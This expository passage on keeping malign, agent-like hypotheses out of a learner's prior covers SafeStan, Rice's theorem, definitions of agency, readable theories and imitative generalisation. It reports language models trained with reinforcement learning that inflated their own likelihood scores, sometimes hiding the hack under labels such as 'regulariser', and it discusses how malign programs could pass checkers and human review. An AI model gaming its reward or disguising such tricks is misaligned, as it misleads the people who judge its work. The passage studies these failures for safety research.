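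The objection is that a table can need far more data than a planner. With 1,000 squares and as many possible goals, the warehouse robot has a million combinations of position and goal. Specifying each takes ten bits, so a table with 20-bit contexts has just enough leaves. But if the shelves are so irregular that the robot's move in one square barely helps predict its move in the next, the table needs data on every combination, which takes at least a million moves. The planner with loops needed only about 1,100 moves to overtake random guessing. By then the table has data on about 0.1 percent of the combinations, while the planner can predict the robot's move in all of them.

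People also change as they learn, and their circumstances rarely repeat exactly, so they are not stationary sources. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. It therefore seems unlikely that a table of realistic size could compress text ideally. But the argument doesn't prove that a good predictor has to represent people's plans. The neural networks at the top of the benchmark don't settle this either, because compressed size doesn't show how a network makes its predictions.

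A model class without planners may lose very little accuracy when predicting commuters, shoppers and poker players with fixed strategies. It loses far more when someone thinks through a new problem. For example, if a person spends a year thinking in a sealed room and gives only one answer at the end, a table that predicts by counting earlier answers has no data to use.

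## A language fragment checked by machine

A context tree excludes planners because it can do little more than count. A designer could instead keep most of a general-purpose language and have a machine check every program before the learner considers it. In March 2026, Karwowski and colleagues published SafeStan, a checker that accepts only part of the Stan language. They designed it to prevent score inflation, not to exclude simulated agents. But they proved that their restrictions work in an idealised language, so SafeStan is a good case for studying what a machine can verify about a theory.

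### Scores that do not add up to one

Let Z_p(y) be the probability that a program p reports for the data y. If p is a proper theory, its probabilities for all possible data add up to one:

Σ_y Z_p(y) = 1

For real-valued data, an integral replaces the sum. Karwowski and colleagues call it likelihood hacking when the total is anything other than one.

Most probabilistic languages make this easy, because they let a program add any number to the logarithm of its score. The instruction is "target +=" in Stan, "factor" in WebPPL and "Potential" in PyMC. Statisticians have legitimate uses for it, such as writing a prior that the language doesn't provide. One program that Karwowski and colleagues collected used it to add 9.21, which multiplies every probability by about 10,000. The program reported a "probability" of about 4,400 for three coin tosses.

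A program can also hack without this instruction. If it reads the data first and then predicts exactly what it has read, it gives each of the eight possible sequences of three tosses a probability of 1, for a total of 8. It can also count the same observation twice. For a measurement whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, this raises the peak density from about 4 to about 16 and the total to 2.8. Counting a fair coin toss twice lowers the total to one half, so not every hack raises the score.

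The length penalties discussed earlier don't work if programs can inflate their own likelihoods, because the penalties assume that no theory has more than one unit of probability to spread over the data. The Stan instruction "target+=1e9;" takes 12 characters, or 96 bits, and adds 1.4 billion bits to a program's apparent log-likelihood. Any program with that line, whether a malign hypothesis or complete nonsense, would outweigh every normalized theory of reasonable length.

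### Training a model to write theories

To find out whether hacking arises in practice, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write PyMC programs. Each prompt contained three tosses of a coin with a randomly drawn bias. At each training step, the model wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts, and reinforcement learning then made programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a program reported for the three tosses. A proper theory's reward cannot exceed zero, because no probability exceeds one.

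| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs that add to their own score | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above zero | 64 | 42 |

Every five steps, the researchers summed the probabilities that each of a few programs gave to all eight sequences. At step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run failed this test. The most extreme rewards ranged from 7 to the cap of 20. Every program with a reward above 3 added to its own score, sometimes under a label such as "regulariser" or "smoothness" that made the line look like ordinary statistics.

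In a separate test of seven untrained language models, a rough automatic classifier found hacks in 0.8 percent of 1,400 programs. That suggests training made hacking more common, but Qwen3-4B wasn't one of the seven. One of the catalogued hacks comes from step 0, presumably before training had changed the model. Only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs earned a reward that no proper theory could earn. The experiment shows that a model will stumble on hacks quickly, but not that it will come to depend on them.

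A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, wrote Stan programs that fit a straight line to data. One program added the squares of its errors to its score, so it scored higher the worse it predicted. It scored 1,842, while the average was about −3. The model kept finding hacks during training, but Karwowski and colleagues could not get it to adopt them. They attribute this mainly to a collapse in variety, which left the model writing near-copies of a few ordinary programs.

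### Three rules and a proof

The safe fragment adds three rules to a small idealised language:

1. A program must observe each data value exactly once and cannot use it in any other way before that. Afterwards the value is an ordinary variable.
2. A program cannot add anything to its score directly.
3. A program cannot add two distributions together, which would give a total of two. It can still mix them, for example 30 percent of one and 70 percent of the other.

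The proof that these rules prevent hacking uses induction to show that the smallest programs have a total of one and that every way of combining programs preserves that total. A program that only draws a random value or returns a result uses no data, and its total is one. A program that observes a single value assigns that value its probability under a proper distribution, and the probabilities of all possible values add up to one.

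Now suppose that a program observes y₁ and then y₂, and that its prediction of y₂ may depend on y₁. The total is

Σ_{y₁} Σ_{y₂} q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁) = Σ_{y₁} q(y₁) · 1 = 1

For example, suppose the first toss is heads with probability 0.7, and the second is heads with probability 0.9 if the first was heads and 0.2 if it was tails. The sequences HH, HT, TH and TT then have probabilities of 0.63, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.24, which add up to one. An if-statement can choose between two programs only if both observe the same data values, so its total is a weighted average of the two programs' totals, which are both one. The proof for real-valued data follows the same steps, but it also has to justify changing the order of the integrals.

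The theorem implies that, for programs in the fragment, the expected score on new data equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the program's distribution is from the true one. Maximising the expected score therefore selects the most accurate theory. The theorem doesn't cover implementation faults, such as numeric overflow.

### How the checkers performed

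Karwowski and colleagues wrote a checker for each of two real languages. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 hacks they had collected and accepted an honest program included for comparison. The test was not hard, because they had chosen the 20 from the highest-scoring programs and a ban on Potential was enough to catch them all. They note that a PyMC checker can never be complete, because Python lets a program alter almost anything while it runs.

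Stan restricts programs more than PyMC does, so SafeStan could be designed to give a firmer guarantee. A light version of SafeStan checked 4,800 programs over 12 training steps, after their PyMC code was translated into Stan, and penalised eight. In five of these, a preliminary filter had found only the word "Potential" in a comment. Across all the audited three-toss runs, 11 of 961 programs sampled without any check in the training loop had probabilities that didn't add up to one, compared with none of 638 sampled with a check. If the checks had made no difference, about seven of the 638 should have failed. Some of the checks used another language model as a judge instead of SafeStan, so the improvement can't be attributed to SafeStan alone.

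The restrictions also exclude theories that people use. The researchers gathered 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, tutorials and public collections, and had a language model try to rewrite each one for SafeStan.

| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Works unchanged | 315 | 27% |
| Needs minor changes | 406 | 35% |
| Needs major changes | 442 | 38% |

The first two rows make up the 62 percent that they count as compatible. They project that two changes would raise this to 79.5 percent. Replacing improper priors, which spread infinite total weight over the parameters, with wide but proper ones would add 164 models, and a built-in instruction for mixtures would add 40. Many of the rest need calculations that Stan users write by hand, such as those for hidden Markov models, studies in which animals are caught, marked and released, and patients who leave a study before it ends.

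Some of the minor changes may weaken the guarantee. In one example from the rewriting instructions, the new model receives a second copy of the observed data, which SafeStan treats as background information. That copy is harmless because the model never uses it to make predictions. But a program able to add such a copy could read the answers from it and still pass SafeStan's check. The training setup prevents this by fixing in advance which data a program receives.

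### A planner that passes every rule

The idealised language has if-statements, named intermediate results and any built-in functions the designer supplies, but no recursion, nested inference or functions that take other functions as inputs. Its features are enough to write an unrolled planner, which takes a single line if one of the built-in functions is a chess engine.

SafeStan allows much more, including loops, though it bans observations and priors inside them. In Stan, a user-defined function can change the score directly only if its name ends in a special suffix such as "_lp". SafeStan bans the "_lp" functions and user-defined distributions but allows ordinary functions. The published rules don't forbid functions that call themselves or while loops that run forever. A programmer could therefore use SafeStan to write an interpreter for any other language, limited only by the computer's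 memory. By the condition given earlier, this kind of check cannot exclude agents.

This version of the number-line planner follows all the published rules:

```
functions {
  vector q(int s, int k) {
    vector[3] u;
    for (a in 1:3) {
      int z = s + a - 2;
      u[a] = (z == 3) + (k > 1 ? max(q(z, k - 1)) : 0);
    }
    return u;
  }
}
data { int<lower=1, upper=3> y; }
parameters { real<lower=0> b; }
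model {
  b ~ exponential(1);
  y ~ categorical_logit(b * q(0, 4));
}
```

The function q takes a position and the number of moves remaining, and returns the best total score the agent can reach for each possible first move, which is to step left, stay put or step right. The agent scores a point for each move that ends at 3. From 0 with four moves, the three scores are 0, 1 and 2. The data y is the agent's first move, and b sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. If b is 1, the probabilities of the three moves are 9, 24 and 67 percent, and they add up to 100 percent for any b. The program observes y once, never changes its own probability score directly, and uses only built-in distributions.

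The ten-line WebPPL planner would break the same rules, but only because it uses `factor` to favour good moves. The Stan program gets the same effect from a built-in distribution.

Malign hypotheses can also pass the check. A program may use data it has already observed, so it can predict accurately until some signal appears and then give the true outcome a probability of nearly zero, while its probabilities still add up to one. The program that prints ten zeros and then ones is also properly normalised. The rules do stop a malign hypothesis from gaining weight through a line like "target+=1e9;", so it has to gain weight by predicting well, as a benign hypothesis does. This was already true in the original argument about the Solomonoff prior.

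### Rice's theorem and cautious checking

A checker that did look for agents would face a general limit that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs in a universal language have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program in that language whether it has the property.

The proof generalises the earlier argument about a program that runs an arbitrary program q and then starts a planner. In place of the planner, it uses any program that has the property, provided that a program which never outputs anything lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it.)

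Normalisation is a property of this kind. In SafeStan, a program could observe a coin toss and then loop forever if the result was heads. It would never return a score for heads, so its total would fall below one. No checker can detect every such loop. The proof for the idealised language avoids this problem because every program in that language halts. The loop is harmless because it can only lower the program's score.

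Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to "contains a planner", because that property concerns how a program arrives at its output. The warehouse planner and a complete list of the robot's moves make the same predictions, but only the planner compares moves by their results. The earlier argument with q and the planner covers this case.

These results rule out only a checker that is right about every program. A cautious checker can instead accept the programs it can prove safe and reject all the others. SafeStan does this for normalisation. Many of the 442 models it would reject are normalised, including the hand-written mixtures, but they use an instruction that could also be used for hacking.

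A cautious checker for agents is harder to design than one for normalisation. The proof about normalisation relies on normalised parts always combining into a normalised whole, so that checker only has to examine one instruction at a time. This doesn't work for planning, because harmless parts can combine into a planner. The Stan planner, for example, consists of additions, comparisons and a maximum.

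Banning the combination would exclude far more than planners. The Viterbi algorithm, which engineers use to decode radio signals and find the most likely words in a recording, repeats the same kind of update as the warehouse planner, but with log probabilities instead of scores. A person could probably tell the two programs apart by their variable names, but a checker couldn't, because the programs differ only in what their numbers represent.

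### Definitions of an agent

SafeStan enforces a formula. An equivalent checker for agents would need an exact definition of an agent, and researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) starts by defining an agent as an entity that exists inside a larger system and shows perception, action and goal-directedness. The paper calls this definition very weak because it accepts any goal, and it counts all living things, including bacteria, as agents. A checker that applied it would reject many programs that simulate biology.

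*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes one approach to defining individual agents, which measures how well we can predict a system by assuming that it maximises some utility, a numerical measure of what it wants. This test uses only behaviour, so it gives the same result for a planner and for a list of the same moves. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that successfully predicting an action this way doesn't explain the mechanism behind it. It requires that a system start its own actions and determine its own goals. The number-line planner would presumably fail this test, because a programmer wrote its goal.

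*Discovering Agents* (2022) comes closest to a definition that a checker could use. It defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and it describes experiments that can detect this in principle, under some assumptions. In the Stan planner, such a test might change the line that computes z so that move 1 goes right and move 3 goes left. The scores would reverse from 0, 1, 2 to 2, 1, 0, and the agent's preferred move would switch, while a stored list of moves would stay the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this idea and requires an agent to generate actions, model their outcomes, and adapt. Its examples include a self-driving car and a robotic gripper. It adds that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans.

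| Test | Number-line planner | List of the same moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming utility maximisation predicts it well | yes | yes |
| It adapts when its actions have different effects | yes | no |
| It determines its own goals | no | no |

The experiment with the Stan planner was easy because one line describes the world and the rest describes the agent. In a Game of Life program, every line describes the world, and any agents are patterns that appear after a long run. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) points out that a strict definition needs a way to find which parts of a system make up the agent, because we can't always draw that border in advance. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 2^1,000,000 possible subsets, so a checker could not try them all. Changing the rules to see whether an agent adapts would probably destroy the agent. A civilisation that acts through many members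 is even harder to identify, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes that philosophical accounts of collective agents generally lack the formal tools to do so.

Even a perfect test for agency would reject models of the chess player, the warehouse robot and the person putting off a task along with the malign hypotheses, because none of these definitions depends on whether the agent knows about the learner or wants to influence it. A checker needs no definition of agency if it accepts only programs too simple to plan, such as context trees, but it would exclude the same useful theories.

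## Theories that people can read

A person could probably distinguish the warehouse planner from the Viterbi algorithm, even though no checker could. A designer might therefore accept only theories that people can read, and let people reject any that seem to contain an agent with plans of its own.

A theory can be called "readable" because its text is legible, its variables are familiar, or its consequences are foreseeable. The text is legible if a person can read it through and know what every symbol does. The variables are familiar if they stand for things people already know about, such as rainfall or a patient's temperature. The consequences are foreseeable, which is the most demanding requirement, if someone who has read the theory can tell what it will predict in new situations. Only foreseeable consequences would directly protect the learner from a malign hypothesis. Legible text and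 familiar variables help only if they make the consequences easier to foresee.

### Machines that fit on one line

This is a complete program:

`1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA`

The string describes a Turing machine with five states, A to E, and an endless tape of zeros and ones. Each group of six characters belongs to one state. The first three give the action if the machine reads a 0, and the last three if it reads a 1. "1RB" means write a 1, move one cell to the right and go to state B. The dashes mean the machine stops if it reads a 0 in state E. There are 21¹⁰ possible tables of this size, so picking one takes 44 bits.

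This machine stops after 47,176,870 steps when started on a tape of zeros. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, and a modern computer can easily run it to the end. But until 2024 nobody could prove that it runs longer than any other five-state machine that eventually stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which came out of an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge. The machines still running after 47 million steps were the difficult ones, because somebody has to understand what a machine is doing to prove that it never stops, whereas a computer can show that a machine stops just by running it.

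The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then repeats itself forever. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 10²⁶ years to reach the repetition.

One encouraging sign is that the general methods failed on only one machine in 14 million. The rate for six states is similar so far: of about 33 billion machines, roughly 2,000 have needed individual proofs and another 1,200 remain unsolved. But a learner favours theories that predict complicated data well, and those are probably harder to analyse than most.

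Antihydra, one of the unsolved six-state machines, can be translated into ordinary arithmetic. The translation is a sequence that starts with 8. If a number n is even, the next number is 3n/2, and if n is odd, the next number is (3n − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. These rules are easy to follow and their variables are familiar, yet nobody has been able to prove whether the machine stops.

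Mathematicians strongly expect that Antihydra never halts. If odd and even numbers occurred as randomly as fair coin tosses, the probability of it ever halting would be about 5 × 10^(−224,394,395). Treating the numbers as coin tosses seems reasonable for arithmetic, but it would be a poor way to predict a process in which an agent chooses the outcomes.

Somewhat larger machines encode famous problems. One has 25 states, takes about 333 bits to write down, and stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Another has 748 states and stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Writing this machine down takes about 17,300 bits, which is close to Hutter's guess for the shortest description of known physics.

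### Agents that the text never mentions

Reading a program works best when somebody has written the agent into it. In the Stan planner, the goal is the test "z == 3", and a reader who knows Stan would find it in a minute or two. The same reader would notice if the score depended on what the learner's owners decided next. This is useful because a time limit does not exclude compact, written-out agents.

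Reading a program is much less helpful for detecting agents that arise as it runs, as in the Game of Life. Likewise, someone could study every known law of physics without finding a hint that the universe contains people. They would have to work out chemistry and then evolution to get from the laws to us.

Names can also mislead. Renaming the planner's function "habit" and its position variable "season" leaves the program's predictions unchanged, but a hurried reader might then take it for a model of seasonal habits. The score-inflating programs labelled as regularisation show that a language model can produce misleading labels.

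In 2024, somebody hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems include. The project's source code is public, but most of the malicious code was in binary files disguised as test data. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the back door after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. A theory of one or two pages would be much easier to review than XZ Utils, provided that it didn't include binary files.

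Variables with familiar meanings are hard to guarantee even when nobody is trying to deceive. In the Scientist AI, a piece of ordinary text gives each variable its meaning. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio (2025), in the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, answers that a variable's meaning might drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but he can't completely rule it out, and he suggests testing whether the variables still mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean.

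Suppose the meaning of a variable called "the patient has recovered" drifts towards "the doctor wrote that the patient has recovered". If the two differ in one record out of a thousand, a theory predicts the records almost equally well with either meaning. Bengio's design tries to keep the two meanings separate by marking most of the training text as something somebody wrote, and marking only what is certain as true. A comparison with a language model should catch a word that has changed its everyday meaning. It seems less likely to catch a change that matters only in rare situations, even though one such situation is enough for a malign hypothesis to do harm.

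### Readable theories with unreadable answers

Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI's theories to be more or less readable by default. Scientists explain things with concise causal mechanisms, in mathematics or ordinary language, and the system's preference for short theories that predict well should lead it to similar explanations.

But making a program shorter can make it harder to read. In the ten-line WebPPL planner, the name "eu" occurs three times. Changing it to "expectedScore" would help a reader but add 33 characters, or 264 bits. The length penalty would therefore favour the version with "eu" by 2²⁶⁴ to 1, unless the designer excluded names from the length count. The five-state machine is about as compact as a program can be, and it has no meaningful names.

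Bengio and colleagues do not expect the system's answers to be as readable as its theories. Most questions leave out some relevant causes, and the inference machine can only approximate the average over the possibilities for those causes. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but predicts its path by intuition. A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations of an answer, but reading and approving a theory still does not show what the network will conclude from it.

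### The exception for learned predictors

The Scientist AI's last resort, a mechanism that contains the parameters of a machine-learning model, lets arbitrary programs back in. Take a single artificial neuron that computes

1 − max(0, x + y − 1)

from two inputs, x and y, that are each 0 or 1. The result is 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 1. Engineers call this a NAND gate, and they can build any logic circuit out of NAND gates. A large enough network can therefore carry out any computation that finishes within a fixed number of steps. The number-line planner, at about 48,000 gates, would fit in a network that is small by current standards. If a network feeds its output back into itself, there need not be a fixed limit. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such networks can simulate any Turing machine. The parameters of a network are in effect the text of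 a program, in a language that people can't read.

A network with a million parameters at eight bits each has a length penalty of eight million bits. If it predicts even 0.1 bits per observation better than the best readable theory, it makes up for that penalty after 80 million observations. Collections of speech, images and text are often larger than that.

A theory can also avoid most of this penalty by containing code that trains the network, because what a program learns doesn't count towards its length. A few thousand bits might be enough to describe the network and its learning rule. The program trains the network on all the earlier data before each prediction. A reviewer would see a page of ordinary training code, and anything the training produced, including a planner, would exist only while the program ran.

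The number of inputs limits how much an opaque part can hide. A mechanism with three true-or-false parents is equivalent to a table of eight numbers, however large the network that computes them, so a reader can print the table and ignore the network. With 20 parents, the table has 1,048,576 rows, which a computer can still search. But a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 240,000 bits, so the table would need 2^240,000 rows. A designer could limit the exception to opaque parts whose tables are small enough to print. That would rule out networks that work on images or long texts, which are the main reason for the exception. It also wouldn't make the whole theory foreseeable, since many copies of one small table can form a computer, as in Rule 110.

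### Asking people which theories are plausible

Another approach is to let people supply the prior. Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version of a proposal by Christiano. Her example is a system that learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photos. All the huskies in these photos are on snow, but some that it must recognise later are on grass. One hypothesis is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. Both fit the labelled photos. Nothing in particular makes an ordinary neural network favour the first, but people have reason to prefer it even if they have never heard of huskies.

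In Barnes's scheme, a hypothesis Z is a set of written instructions for labelling photos. People compare hypotheses by plausibility, and they also judge how likely a label is for a given photo if the instructions are right. Machine-learning models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, because nobody could make enough of them by hand. The system then searches for the Z with the highest value of

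log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

where P(Z) is the plausibility that people give to the instructions, and yᵢ is the label of photo xᵢ. Next, people use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photos, including some huskies on grass. A final model learns to imitate these labels and does the rest. No network has to guess how a rule learned on snow carries over to grass, because people make that step.

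Data can outweigh the human prior too. Suppose people find the wolf-like dog description 1,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, a preference of about ten bits. If the white-pixel rule gives the correct labels an average probability of 0.96, and the description gives them 0.95 because some of the photos are blurry, each photo favours the white-pixel rule by roughly 0.015 bits. After about 660 photos, the white-pixel rule is ahead. People would have to reject the rule outright to exclude it permanently.

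One protection against hidden agents in this scheme is that somebody has to work out what a hypothesis implies for each photo. The class of hypotheses is universal in principle, because any program can be written in English as instructions for a person to follow. But a person who carries out one instruction a second gets through only 3,600 in an hour, which is a far stricter limit than any designer would put on a computer. Instructions that depend on simulating a civilisation would therefore give no usable labels and would score badly. The scheme also ensures that a person, or a model imitating one, has worked through the consequences of the winning hypothesis, at least for the labelled photos.

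The drawback is that people can't put everything they know into words, let alone everything a network can learn. Barnes gives the example of writing instructions that would let a blind person label photos. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges by calculating with individual pixels, and both the text and the work would be enormous. She expects protein folding to be harder still, because people can at least draw on their good eyesight when explaining how to recognize dogs in photos. Searching for the best text is also difficult, because a small change in wording doesn't reliably show which direction is better. She suggests having people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate how they do it.

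To get past these limits, researchers would give people AI assistants. A person might divide a question among many copies of an assistant, or listen to two AI systems debate the answer. Z could then contain as much text as a library. *notes on learning the prior* points out that this help works better for using Z than for judging it. A person labeling one photo may need only the paragraph about dogs that look similar, but would have to take in all of Z to judge whether it is plausible as a whole.

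Suppose Z has 1,000 pages and one of them contains the malign instructions. Someone who reads 20 pages at random has a two percent chance of seeing that page. If the instructions are split between two pages that each look innocent, the chance of seeing both is about 0.04 percent. A debate might do better, because an opponent who had read the whole text could point to the two pages, provided the opponent recognised the problem and had a reason to mention it.

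Barnes also considers using a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". The person could then run the network for the steps that are hard to put into words. But somebody could label the part that detects snow "husky detector", and the network would fit the labelled photos just as well. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tails and fur. Barnes quotes Geoffrey Irving's opinion that "Z-is-weights is a likely endpoint", meaning that a Z good enough to compete with ordinary machine learning would probably be the network itself. People would then have to understand a trained network, which the readable text was meant to avoid.

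The final model in the scheme is also a neural network, and even a perfectly readable Z would not prevent it from giving rare disastrous answers that testing misses. Suppose the model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N questions by itself. If each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being disastrous, the model has about a 90 percent chance of getting through N test questions without a disaster, but a 63 percent chance of at least one over the next 10N questions.

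### Language models that write statistical models

Scientists can already have language models write theories in Stan. *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues) describes a system of two language-model agents that takes over much of a statistician's work. The first agent explores the data by running code and looking at plots, then sends a short report to the second, which writes several Stan programs and fits them to the data. The first agent then compares data simulated from the fitted programs with the real data and reports what the programs missed, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the system picks the program that best predicts each observation from all the others.

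The system matched or beat programs written by experts on four of five standard datasets and did worse on the fifth, counts of breeding peregrine falcons. Its largest gain was on radon measurements from 12,573 homes, where its program scored 734 points better in log-probability, or about 0.08 bits per home.

In the procedure that Farhang and colleagues describe, no person reads a program before the system picks it. The agents check whether the fitting worked, how well the program predicts, and whether its simulated data look right. None of these checks tests for hidden behaviour. For example, a branch that applied only to measurements taken after next year would not change the program's score or any of the plots. A scientist could read the winning program afterwards, and Stan programs for data like these are often short enough to read, but the scientist would still be relying on the variable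 names the language model chose.

A single equation is easier to read than a Stan program with separate levels for individuals and groups, but in the same experiments it fitted the data less well. Farhang and colleagues compared their system, which writes Stan programs, with two others that search for one equation. For the responses of smell neurons in fly larvae, the better of the two equations explained 24 percent of the variation and the Stan program 74 percent. For the wingbeats of flying flies, the figures were 76 and 95 percent. All of these come from the data used for fitting, which favours the more flexible programs, so the true gaps may be smaller. But they suggest that a designer who insisted on single equations would lose a good deal of accuracy, and could recover much of it with a page of Stan.

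### Short theories without opaque parts

The strictest reasonable version of this restriction would accept only theories of a page or two, with familiar variables and no learned parts with tables too large to print. Reviewers would read each theory and simulate its predictions before anyone used it.

Reading a theory and simulating it catch different problems. If a million simulated runs show no bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A theory that misbehaves only when it meets a particular 64-bit number would almost certainly pass this test. But that number, or a rule for producing it, has to be in the theory's text, where a reader can ask why it is there. A reader might miss a planner whose parts have misleading names, but a simulation would show its predictions changing whenever the rewards in the simulated world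 changed.

Neither method catches an agent that develops from simple rules over a very long run. Reviewers could reject every theory whose simulation they cannot finish. That would remove the simulated civilisations, but mainly because of the time limit and not because reviewers understood the theories.

For the agents that remain, the value of a review depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. If they miss one malign theory in 100, the review cuts the odds in favour of such theories by a factor of 100, as would a length penalty of 6.6 bits. Missing one in a million is equivalent to a 20-bit penalty. These penalties are small compared with the differences in length between theories, and a search that keeps proposing theories until reviewers accept one will tend to find theories that look harmless. Reviewing is also slow, since 10,000 theories at half an hour each would take one person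 about two and a half working years.

The restriction would do little harm in fields where experts already write short models, such as hospital statistics or the radon data. It could also allow theories of chess players. The search for good moves fits on a page, and a reviewer can see that its goal is to win at chess, even though no reviewer could foresee a strong player's moves. The reviewer only needs to foresee that nothing in the program chooses outputs for their effect on the learner.

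This restriction harms prediction most where nobody knows a short theory in familiar terms. A learner under it couldn't recognise a face or transcribe speech, and it would predict protein folding poorly. It could also predict little about the person who thinks for a year in a sealed room. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and even if a page of rules could generate them all, no reviewer could foresee from those rules what the person would say.
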